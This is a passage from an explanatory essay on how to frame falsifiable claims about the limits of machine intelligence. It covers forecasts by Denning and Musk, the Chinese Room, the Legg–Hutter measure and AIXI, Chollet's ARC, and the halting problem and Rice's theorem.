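# How to construct a scientifically grounded argument about the limits of machine intelligence

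## What a claim about the limits of machine intelligence says

The limits of machine intelligence are the bounds, if any exist, on how well artificial systems can perform tasks that require thought when people do them, such as proving a theorem, holding a conversation, diagnosing an illness or running a company. Most arguments about these limits concern two hypothetical kinds of machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be about as capable as a person across most mental tasks, though definitions differ. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people across almost all of them. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that AGI will never exist, and some technologists hold that a superintelligence could do practically anything. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, remarked that people who forecast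 AI disagree wildly but are still confident. Part of the problem is that many of these claims are worded with so little detail that no observation could count against them.

### Two claims as people make them

The computer scientist Peter Denning, best known for his work on computer memory, argues in *Turing's Mistake* (2027) that machines will never reach human-level intelligence. The publisher's announcement of the book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes his claim that language models "cannot know or understand the meaning of what they are saying". Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on them.

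No experiment can test that sentence as it stands, because it names no task that a system without understanding would fail. If a model translates a poem, explains why a joke is funny and takes a sarcastic instruction as its writer meant it, Denning can reply without contradicting himself that it did all this by manipulating words. He also rejects one way of confirming machine intelligence, the imitation game, which is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. So even a flawless performance in that game would not refute his claim.

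Elon Musk has made a claim of the "anything" kind. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reports his forecast, from a London discussion with Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, of a time when nobody needs a job: "The AI will be able to do everything". The forecast has no list of tasks and no date, so a machine that fails at something in 2030, or in 2130, doesn't refute it. Taken literally, it is already false, because "everything" includes building a perpetual motion machine. Nobody takes it literally, so each listener supplies a different list of tasks.

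Musk has since added dates. In July 2026, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he predicted that AI systems may surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years. The prediction doesn't include a unit of measurement. Nobody knows how to add up the intelligence of eight billion people, so in 2031 two observers could look at the same machines and disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

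### The full form

A limit claim has four blanks to fill. In words: for every system S in class C with resources at most R, performance on task T is at most b. In symbols, with r(S) for the resources that S uses and P_T(S) for its score on T:

$$\text{for every } S \in C \text{ with } r(S) \le R: \quad P_T(S) \le b$$

A made-up example is the claim that no language model released before 2026 gets more than half of a random set of 20-digit multiplications right when working without a calculator and writing at most 1,000 words per problem. Anyone with access to the models could test whether it is true. Changing any of these details makes it a different claim. If the models could use a calculator, for instance, it would almost certainly be false.

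The theory of computation has some standard ways to fill in the blanks. For C, the widest class commonly used is the class of *Turing machines*, which Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a head that moves along an endless tape, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and follows a finite table of rules. It is slow, but it can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, so a proof about all Turing machines covers every program anyone could write.

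For R, theorists usually consider how running time grows with the size n of the problem. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million steps, which take a thousandth of a second on a computer that does a billion steps a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in a large family for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, meaning a theorem about the hardest instances of a problem. It may imply nothing about the instances that arise in practice, such as the delivery routes that firms plan well every day.

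In experiments on language models, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so it supplies T and a scale for b. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. It belongs under R because each extra step is extra computation. The *harness* is the software around the model in a test: its tools, memory, prompts and output limits. A score describes a model together with its harness, so a claim about "the model" that leaves out the harness is incomplete.

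The claim that AI can do a certain thing negates a limit claim. It means that some system in C, with resources at most R, scores above b on T. The claim that AI can do everything negates every limit claim, so one fundamental limit is enough to refute it. A limit is fundamental if it follows from logic, mathematics or physics and so applies to every possible machine.

### What happens as the class widens

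In the multiplication example, widening C changes what evidence the claim needs and whether it can be true. If C is the models on sale today, a test settles the claim, though the result may not hold for the next release. If C is all language models, including those nobody has built, testing alone can't establish the claim, and its defenders need an argument from how such models work. If C is all computers, or all physical systems, the claim is false, because any laptop can multiply 20-digit numbers exactly.

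So are human brains, and this matters more than it may seem. A limit on all physical systems binds people too. If somebody sets b below what people already do, then people are the counterexample. An argument that machines can never match the human mind therefore has to draw C so that brains fall outside it, and then say which difference between brains and machines does the work. (Someone who thinks the mind is not physical escapes this, at the price of a much larger claim to defend.)

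Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith try to meet that demand in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). According to the University at Buffalo's summary, the book argues that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, because human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it run inside a computer. The claim covers all computers, for all time. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they show only that the modelling is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, which leaves it logically possible. If Rapaport is right, C shrinks from every computer to every computer that people program with today's mathematics. That narrower claim could still be true and interesting, but it doesn't support the "never" in the book's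 title.

An argument can also use evidence about a small class of systems to draw a conclusion about a larger one. Denning cites Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense by hand. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, and expert systems, the rule-based programs it was meant to help, still lacked the background knowledge to be experts. This is good evidence about systems whose knowledge people type in. But Denning's conclusion covers language models, which learn regularities from text without anyone listing them, so Cyc's failure is weak support for a claim about them.

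### One success against many failures

Armstrong and colleagues open their classification of predictions with a Boeing engineer's remark about the 247, a twin-engine plane for ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." One larger plane was enough to refute him, no matter how many smaller ones he might have pointed to.

Every limit claim covers all members of a class, so a single system in C that stays within R and scores above b on T refutes it. Such a system is an existence proof, an actual case that shows a thing is possible. A failure doesn't prove the claim, because it rules out only one system with one harness, and the candidates include every system people have yet to build. A failed test may not even show that the tested system lacks the capability, if "capability" means what a system can do under some suitable conditions. The tester may have cut the output short or worded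 the task badly.

"One success" means one system whose performance exceeds b, not just one lucky answer. If b is 50%, three right answers out of five are weak evidence that a system exceeds it. The success also has to meet the terms of the claim, so a model that saw the answers in training doesn't count, because it did an easier task than T.

By contrast, a single success proves a claim that a machine *will* do something, but no number of failures can refute it unless it sets a deadline. This is why the missing deadline seriously weakens Musk's 2023 forecast.

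A deduction from a theorem or physical law that covers every member of a class can establish a limit for the whole class. The result is as secure as its premises and applies to whatever its definitions cover. For example, conservation of energy implies that every perpetual motion machine anyone builds will fail. Armstrong and colleagues count such impossibility results as predictions in their own right.

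### How much a failure counts

Failures do count for something, and probability theory gives the amount. Write L for the hypothesis that the limit is real and E for the evidence. Bayes's rule, in terms of odds, is:

$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(\text{not } L \mid E)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid \text{not } L)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the limit is real divided by its probability if there is no such limit. The evidence should change the odds by this factor.

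Suppose a system tries a task and fails. If the limit is real, failure was certain. If there is no limit, the task may still be hard, and today's systems might fail at it 90% of the time anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which moves someone who began at even odds from 50% to about 53% confidence that the limit is real. Ten independent failures would multiply the odds by 2.9 and bring that person to 74%. But failures are rarely independent, because models that learn from similar text by similar methods tend to fail together, so the true shift is smaller.

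A better experiment lowers the bottom of the fraction by making failure less likely if the limit doesn't exist. If a system with ample time, good tools and a well-tested harness would fail only 5% of the time without the limit, a failure has a ratio of 20 and raises the same person's confidence in the limit from 50% to 95%.

The same calculation shows how much more a success counts against a limit than a failure counts for it. Suppose leaked answers or scoring bugs produce an apparent success 1% of the time even if the limit is real, and an apparent success occurs 10% of the time if it isn't. An apparent success then cuts the odds on the limit tenfold, while a failure raises them by a factor of only 1.1. Optimists should do this calculation too. If the alleged limit is 90% on some benchmark, a rise in scores from 40% to 60% is about equally likely whether or not the limit exists, so it should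 barely change the odds.

These probabilities are estimates. The 90% in the first example is a judgement about how hard the task is for systems without the limit. Many disputes over failed tests are disagreements about that number, which people seldom write down.

### Tools for taking a claim apart

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and they relate this definition to the philosopher Karl Popper's work on falsifiability. Someone who believes a prediction should expect different observations than someone who doesn't. Much writing about AI fails that standard at first reading, so they collected methods for helping it meet the standard.

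One way to clarify a claim about the limits of machine intelligence is to extract its falsifiable part. Armstrong and colleagues look for the most reasonable testable version of an argument, and accept that its original author may disown the result. They warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own. The extracted claim tends to be narrower than the original. Bruce Edmonds, for example, used the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory to show that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This does not rule out AGI, though it may seem to. Each system may be outperformed in a different circumstance, so there is no single task on which every machine must do badly. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an algorithm could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever encounter.

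Another method is to expose hidden assumptions, the unstated premises that an argument needs. These are often the real source of disagreement. In their example, the philosopher John Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem assumes that a running program is more like an all-knowing formal system than like a person. The method also works on Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The two premises in the Buffalo summary concern *modelling* the brain, while the conclusion concerns *equalling* it. To reach that conclusion, a reader has to assume that a machine must model the brain to match what it does. This is clearly wrong for some tasks, since a laptop multiplies better than any person without modelling a brain. The debate should be about whether it is wrong for all the tasks that make up general intelligence.

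For arguments that extend a pattern into the future, they propose a "counterfactual resiliency check", which means supposing that history had gone a little differently and judging whether the pattern would still hold. The economist Robin Hanson modelled human history as a series of revolutions, in brain size, hunting, farming and industry, and used their timing to forecast the next one. Yet a different climate could have shifted the date of farming, and a Europe without large coal reserves might have industrialised much later. If the dates depend that much on accident, they are a poor basis for a forecast. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes the check more easily. It is hard to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the past half-century without something like it, except perhaps one without free markets. Soviet computers did fall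 far behind, so the check has revealed that extending the trend assumes free markets, which is not apparent from the trend alone.

The paper presents this check as new and unrefined, and it depends on the user's judgment of which other histories were possible. It still helps distinguish a fundamental limit from a record of research so far. Energy is conserved in every alternative history, while "Seventy years of work have not produced AGI" is true only in histories where cheap computing arrived about when it did.

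For claims by famous non-experts, they suggest a smaller exercise, which is to imagine that the claim came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. Musk is a good subject for it. The Economist considers his predictions worth taking seriously because he does more than any other entrepreneur to shape the future. His influence is a fair reason to expect a lot of robots, but it doesn't support the claim that they can do everything.

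### The Chinese Room

The hardest case for extraction is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle supposed that programmers had written a program that converses in Chinese as well as a person does. He imagined himself, with no knowledge of Chinese, locked in a room with the program's instructions on paper. Chinese text comes in, he follows the instructions symbol by symbol, and Chinese text goes out. The room converses exactly as the program would, but Searle understands none of the conversation, and nobody else is in the room to understand it. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the performance.

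Armstrong and colleagues list three assumptions behind Searle's Chinese room argument. Replacing the program with a man and his papers must preserve everything that matters about it, so that intuitions about the room also apply to algorithms. The room must do nothing but manipulate symbols, and people must do something more. Philosophers who don't share these intuitions reject the argument, which Daniel Dennett called an "intuition pump".

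A limit claim doesn't require settling any of this. Searle grants from the start that the program performs as well as a person. His argument specifies a class C (all programs) and a task T (conversation), but no b. Whether or not it is sound, it is compatible with a machine that negotiates and teaches better than anyone alive. Anyone who cites the Chinese Room to show that computers can't do some job is making a different argument, which needs its own defence.

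Armstrong and colleagues do extract three predictions, from the intuitions around the thought experiment more than from the thing itself:

- Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people design better AI.
- The symbolic AI of Searle's day will not succeed, because its builders mistook labels for understanding. A program called SHRDLU could obey "pick up a big red block", but had no grip on redness or blocks in any wider setting.
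- If two teams race to pass the Turing test, equal in everything else, the one that builds with brain-like components is likelier to win than the one that writes ordinary software.

In 2014 they scored the first two as correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI, and said it was too early to judge the third. The score for symbolic AI seems right, but the one for philosophy looks generous, since the decline of one method doesn't show that philosophers helped with the next. The third prediction, about the race between teams, comes closest to a claim about performance, but it needs the extra premise that simulating understanding is harder for a system that has none. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on ordinary digital chips, which counts against the prediction unless artificial neural networks qualify as brain-like, and the prediction gives no way to decide whether they do.

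### Magical claims

A claim is magical if it attributes a power to a machine or a human mind without giving a mechanism or a limit. For machines, the clearest example is the claim that they can do "everything". The roboticist Rodney Brooks has used the word "magic" for much the same fault. The Economist reports that Musk expects machines to provide an infinite supply of goods and services. Robots are a mechanism for making more goods, but not infinitely many, and the claim omits the limits set by metal, energy and land.

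Denning's argument, an example on the human side, rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, plays beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how. Denning says that how people hold such knowledge is "largely a mystery", and that nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. We can say that people have it without appealing to magic, because violinists do play, and showing that an ability exists doesn't require knowing its mechanism. The argument appeals to magic when it concludes that an ability whose workings nobody knows cannot occur in a machine. If no measurement can reveal tacit knowledge in a person, no measurement can show that a machine lacks it. Denning also expects neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge, unreadable to people, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that tacit knowledge by its nature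 resists the physical encoding that all computation needs.

A magical claim may turn out to be true, and somebody may later find the mechanism. Until then, it is useful to add the missing details, which is possible for both Denning's claim and Musk's. Denning comes close to a testable claim when he predicts that no increase in the size of language models will make machine thought indistinguishable from human thought. If he also specified the length of the conversation, how the judges are chosen and the share of them a machine must fool, he would have a limit claim that one model could refute. Musk could forecast that by the end of 2031, for every occupation on a published list, some AI system will do the work as well as the median worker in it, for less than that worker's wage. That forecast would be refuted if no system met this standard for even one occupation on the list by then.

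## Definitions of intelligence and whether they allow a maximum

Musk's forecast about the sum of all human intelligence doesn't include a unit of measurement, and several researchers have tried to define one. Their definitions measure different things, so they lead to different conclusions about whether a most intelligent machine could exist and how close people are to that maximum.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

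The most ambitious attempt at a definition is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses experts' informal definitions of human intelligence into a single one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It then turns this definition into a formula that applies equally to a person, a fly or a chess program.

Their setting is a game in which an *agent* and an *environment* take turns. On each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent isn't told the goal, so it has to learn from the rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent only if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent detects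 the bias and changes its guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its results in all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay a total reward of at most 1.
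- V is the total reward that π can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has about a millionth.

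There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

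Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

### The agent at the top

The measure has an upper limit of 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and an agent's expected total reward in any environment is also at most 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that in a closely related version, where later rewards count for less, every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. This is because one environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another always gives the full reward.

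AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier, gets the highest score. It treats every environment in E as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with the weights in the formula as its starting probabilities. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule, then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. An agent's score is its expected reward under those same starting probabilities, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. This result is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI.

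No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI needs the value of K for every environment and no program can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program with a given output requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those keep running with no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were available, the calculation over all possible futures would be far too large to carry out.

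A maximum that no machine can reach is only a weak limit on machines, because Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close to it as anyone likes. They choose a number of turns so large that the rewards after it hardly matter, and store AIXI's actions for those turns in a table. A computer could follow this table because it is finite, but nobody could build it. Even if the environment can send only two different signals per turn, a table for 100 turns needs more than 10³⁰ entries, and somebody would first have to know what AIXI would do. It is still unknown how high a machine that people could build can score.

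Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that if feasible machines had a ceiling on this measure and people scored above it, then something in people would be beyond computation. This is an unusually clear description of evidence that would support the claim that machines can never match the mind. Nobody has found such a ceiling, and nobody knows what people would score. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that some learning algorithms already do better than people, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

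### The choice of reference machine

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the Legg–Hutter score as a continuum with AIXI at its upper end. An agent's place on it depends on the choice of reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

The choice of reference machine hardly matters for most uses of Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine adds at most a constant to K, the constant being the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. In the Legg–Hutter formula, however, K is in an exponent. If each of two machines can simulate the other with a 10-bit program, switching between them can multiply or divide any environment's weight by up to 1,024.

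The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while agent B scores 0.2 and 0.8. If one reference machine gives the environments weights of 1/2 and 1/4, A has the higher weighted total, 0.475 to 0.3. If another swaps the weights, B has the higher total, 0.45 to 0.275.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Total with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Total with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
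|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent's behavior has changed. A's score minus B's is 0.7 times the first environment's weight minus the second's, so A scores higher whenever the first environment has the larger weight.

Leike and Hutter prove that the full measure can go wrong in the same way, but much more severely. An AIXI built for one reference machine takes some first action. A second machine can give nearly all the weight to a single environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Measured with the second machine, this AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a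 reference machine that gives it a score very close to the maximum.

The choice also affects how AIXI behaves. Leike and Hutter construct a starting belief under which any departure from some fixed policy probably leads to no reward ever again. An AIXI with this belief follows the policy as long as the rewards are tolerable. It then sees nothing that contradicts the belief, so it never learns that the belief is false. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores near the bottom on the original measure. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

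Legg and Hutter had already conceded that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require a machine that a standard computer can simulate with a short program, but this would still leave the choice of standard computer open.

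The weights are open to objection even on a sensible machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them this way. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

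The Legg–Hutter measure has a maximum for every choice of reference universal Turing machine, but which agents score near it depends on that choice. Anyone who claims that people are close to the maximum, or far from it, therefore has to specify the machine.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The table of memorised AIXI moves also shows a disagreement about what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter would count the table as highly intelligent because they judge an agent only by how well it performs. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, would consider it barely intelligent, because he thinks a program that only stores the results of somebody's thinking is no more intelligent than a written proof.

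François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its *priors*), how much practice it had (its *experience*), and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise equally long on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

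Chollet controls for priors and experience because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more of either. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores past situations and responds to each new one with whatever worked in the most similar old one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game, but its ability to cope with anything really new would be tiny and would never grow.

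On a given task, efficiency does have a maximum, because some facts can only come from experience. Suppose the task is to open a lock with a random three-digit code. Each failed attempt rules out only one of 1,000 codes, so the best possible learner needs about 500 attempts on average. A patient child who tries the codes in order already reaches this maximum, and a superintelligence could not need fewer attempts on average without some other source of information.

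Most tasks have more structure than a random code, so a better learner can get more out of each attempt. Chollet sees no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is the upper bound on such tasks. But he rejects any single absolute scale for all possible tasks, including Legg and Hutter's, because he thinks a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a stated range of tasks. He proposes using the human range, which he argues is narrow. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb.

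Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, to put the definition into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is meant to be unfamiliar, which limits how much practice helps. To make comparisons between people and machines fairer, the puzzles contain no words or arrows and rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after: that objects persist and agents pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry.

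An ARC score is only a rough measure of intelligence as Chollet defined it. The percentage of puzzles a system solves measures its skill but not the resources it used to reach that skill. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure skill at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A score of 100% would be the maximum of the test, but systems could keep becoming more efficient learners after reaching it.

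### People as the yardstick

Another family of definitions compares machines directly with people. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score for progress towards AGI covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological model of human cognition, including mathematics, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total.

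Weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice, like the weights in the Legg–Hutter formula. A system that is perfect in nine abilities but can't form any lasting memory scores 90%, the same as a system that reaches 90% in all ten. The two would perform differently in a job, because the first couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next.

The scale also stops at 100%, so a machine that just matches an educated adult in all ten abilities gets the same total as one that is a thousand times better. This cap is reasonable for judging whether a machine has reached the human level, but it isn't evidence of a limit on intelligence.

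IQ has no such cap, but Legg and Hutter note that it measures a person's standing relative to a population, which would be an awkward unit for machines whose performance may differ by many orders of magnitude. IQ tests are also designed on the assumption that a human will take them. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program that could solve the kind of geometric analogies found in these tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the developer has solved the problem, and the program only records the solution.

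In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object more generally that the human standard is shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people stop counting an ability as a mark of intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody has said how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. They also ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably have some general intelligence too.

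### Many abilities under one word

All these definitions end in a single number or threshold, and some critics think this is a mistake. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. He wrote that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and calculators are better than everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

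Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar argument but put more weight on how arbitrary any total score is. If somebody lists every type of mental task, gives each a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, someone else can always produce an equally plausible list with a very different result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that are unfamiliar in people. For example, an image classifier may work under a huge range of conditions and then fail on a picture that has changed in ways no person can see. Such an error doesn't show that the system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. A high IQ score, they add, doesn't show that a language model has general intelligence.

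In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about the same issue. LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that with enough time, memory and data, a brain can in principle learn anything computable.

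LeCun answered that the dispute was largely about vocabulary, and that a person with unlimited pens and paper can indeed carry out any computation, but for most problems would be hopelessly inefficient. He backed this up with a count. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and the number of different rules for answering yes or no to every input is

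$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections. At 32 bits each, that makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which can specify at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ different rules, a vanishingly small fraction of all possible rules.

The count is right, but it applies to machines as well. A data centre with 10²⁰ bits of memory can specify at most 2 to the power of 10²⁰ rules, which is also a vanishing fraction of all possible rules. Nearly all the missing rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody would want. So the argument shows that people are specialised, but it gives no reason to think that machines will do better or worse. As claims about limits, the two men's positions differ in the resources they assume. Hassabis lets time and memory grow without bound when he calls the brain general, while LeCun holds them fixed.

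### Whether "smarter than humans" is meaningless

Kelly's premise seems right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it, because some comparisons give the same result however one weighs the abilities. In the toy example, a third agent that scored 0.95 and 0.85 would beat both A and B on either reference machine, because it outscores them in each environment. Likewise, a machine that did better than people at every mental task would be smarter than humans, and we could tell without calculating a total score.

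The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is unlikely because they expect people to keep some strengths for as long as machines work differently from brains. Their prediction assumes that human and machine performance can be meaningfully compared.

Kelly himself makes a similar prediction, that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones. But a machine only has to outperform people, who are generalists too, and it can use specialised tools such as calculators.

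He also argues that every dimension of intelligence is finite, and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. His own examples of squirrels and calculators show that people are not at the maximum for remembering locations or for arithmetic. The question is open for the other dimensions, and each needs its own evidence.

If a machine is better at some tasks and worse at others, whether it is smarter overall depends on how the tasks are weighted. An employer who needs a translator and one who needs a plumber can reasonably rank the same machine differently, so anyone making the comparison has to say which tasks count and how much.

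## Proofs about every possible computer

Mathematical proofs establish some limits for every computer anyone could build, whatever its speed and memory. In these limit claims, C is the class of all Turing machines and R is unlimited. Nobody seriously disputes the proofs, but people often cite them for tasks they don't cover, so it helps to check what T and b are in each theorem.

### The halting problem

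Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards in search of the largest whole number. The *halting problem* is to decide, from a description of a program and a finite input, whether the program will finish or run forever (Wikipedia, *Halting problem*). Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program and every input.

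A reliable halting test would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. This program halts if and only if the conjecture is false.

The proof assumes that a perfect test exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input x. H always finishes. It outputs "halts" if P would finish on x, and "loops" if P would run forever.
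2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can also serve as an input. H can therefore predict what P does when its input is P's own text.
3. Write a new program D that takes the text of any program P, runs H to get this prediction, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops.
4. Run D on its own text. If H predicts that D halts, D loops. If H predicts that D loops, D halts.
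5. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts step 1, so H cannot exist.

Given any proposed halting test, a programmer can follow this recipe to write a program on which it fails. But the theorem only rules out a test that is right in every one of infinitely many cases. Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no test can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. For any finite list of programs and inputs, there is a program that gets every case right, because it could just look up the answers in a table. Somebody would still have to find those answers, but a machine could settle every case that anyone will ever need without solving the halting problem.

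Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2ⁿ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Waiting that long is impractical, since even 300 bits allow about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Not all the difficult cases are exotic. *Des indécidables à portée de main* (Delahaye, 2016) reports that mathematicians have found statements about quite small Turing machines that nobody can prove or disprove, and that such statements seem less rare than people had thought.

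Machines can still make progress on hard individual questions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Unidivers' *Navier–Stokes*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a version exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 11 September. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If the proof holds up, it will not contradict Turing's theorem, which only rules out a method for answering all such questions.

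### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost everything people want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. The theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

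Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word FIRE. We could then find out whether any program P halts on any input x by writing a program Q that runs P on x, discards P's output, and then prints FIRE. Q prints FIRE if and only if P halts on x, so checking Q would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker exists.

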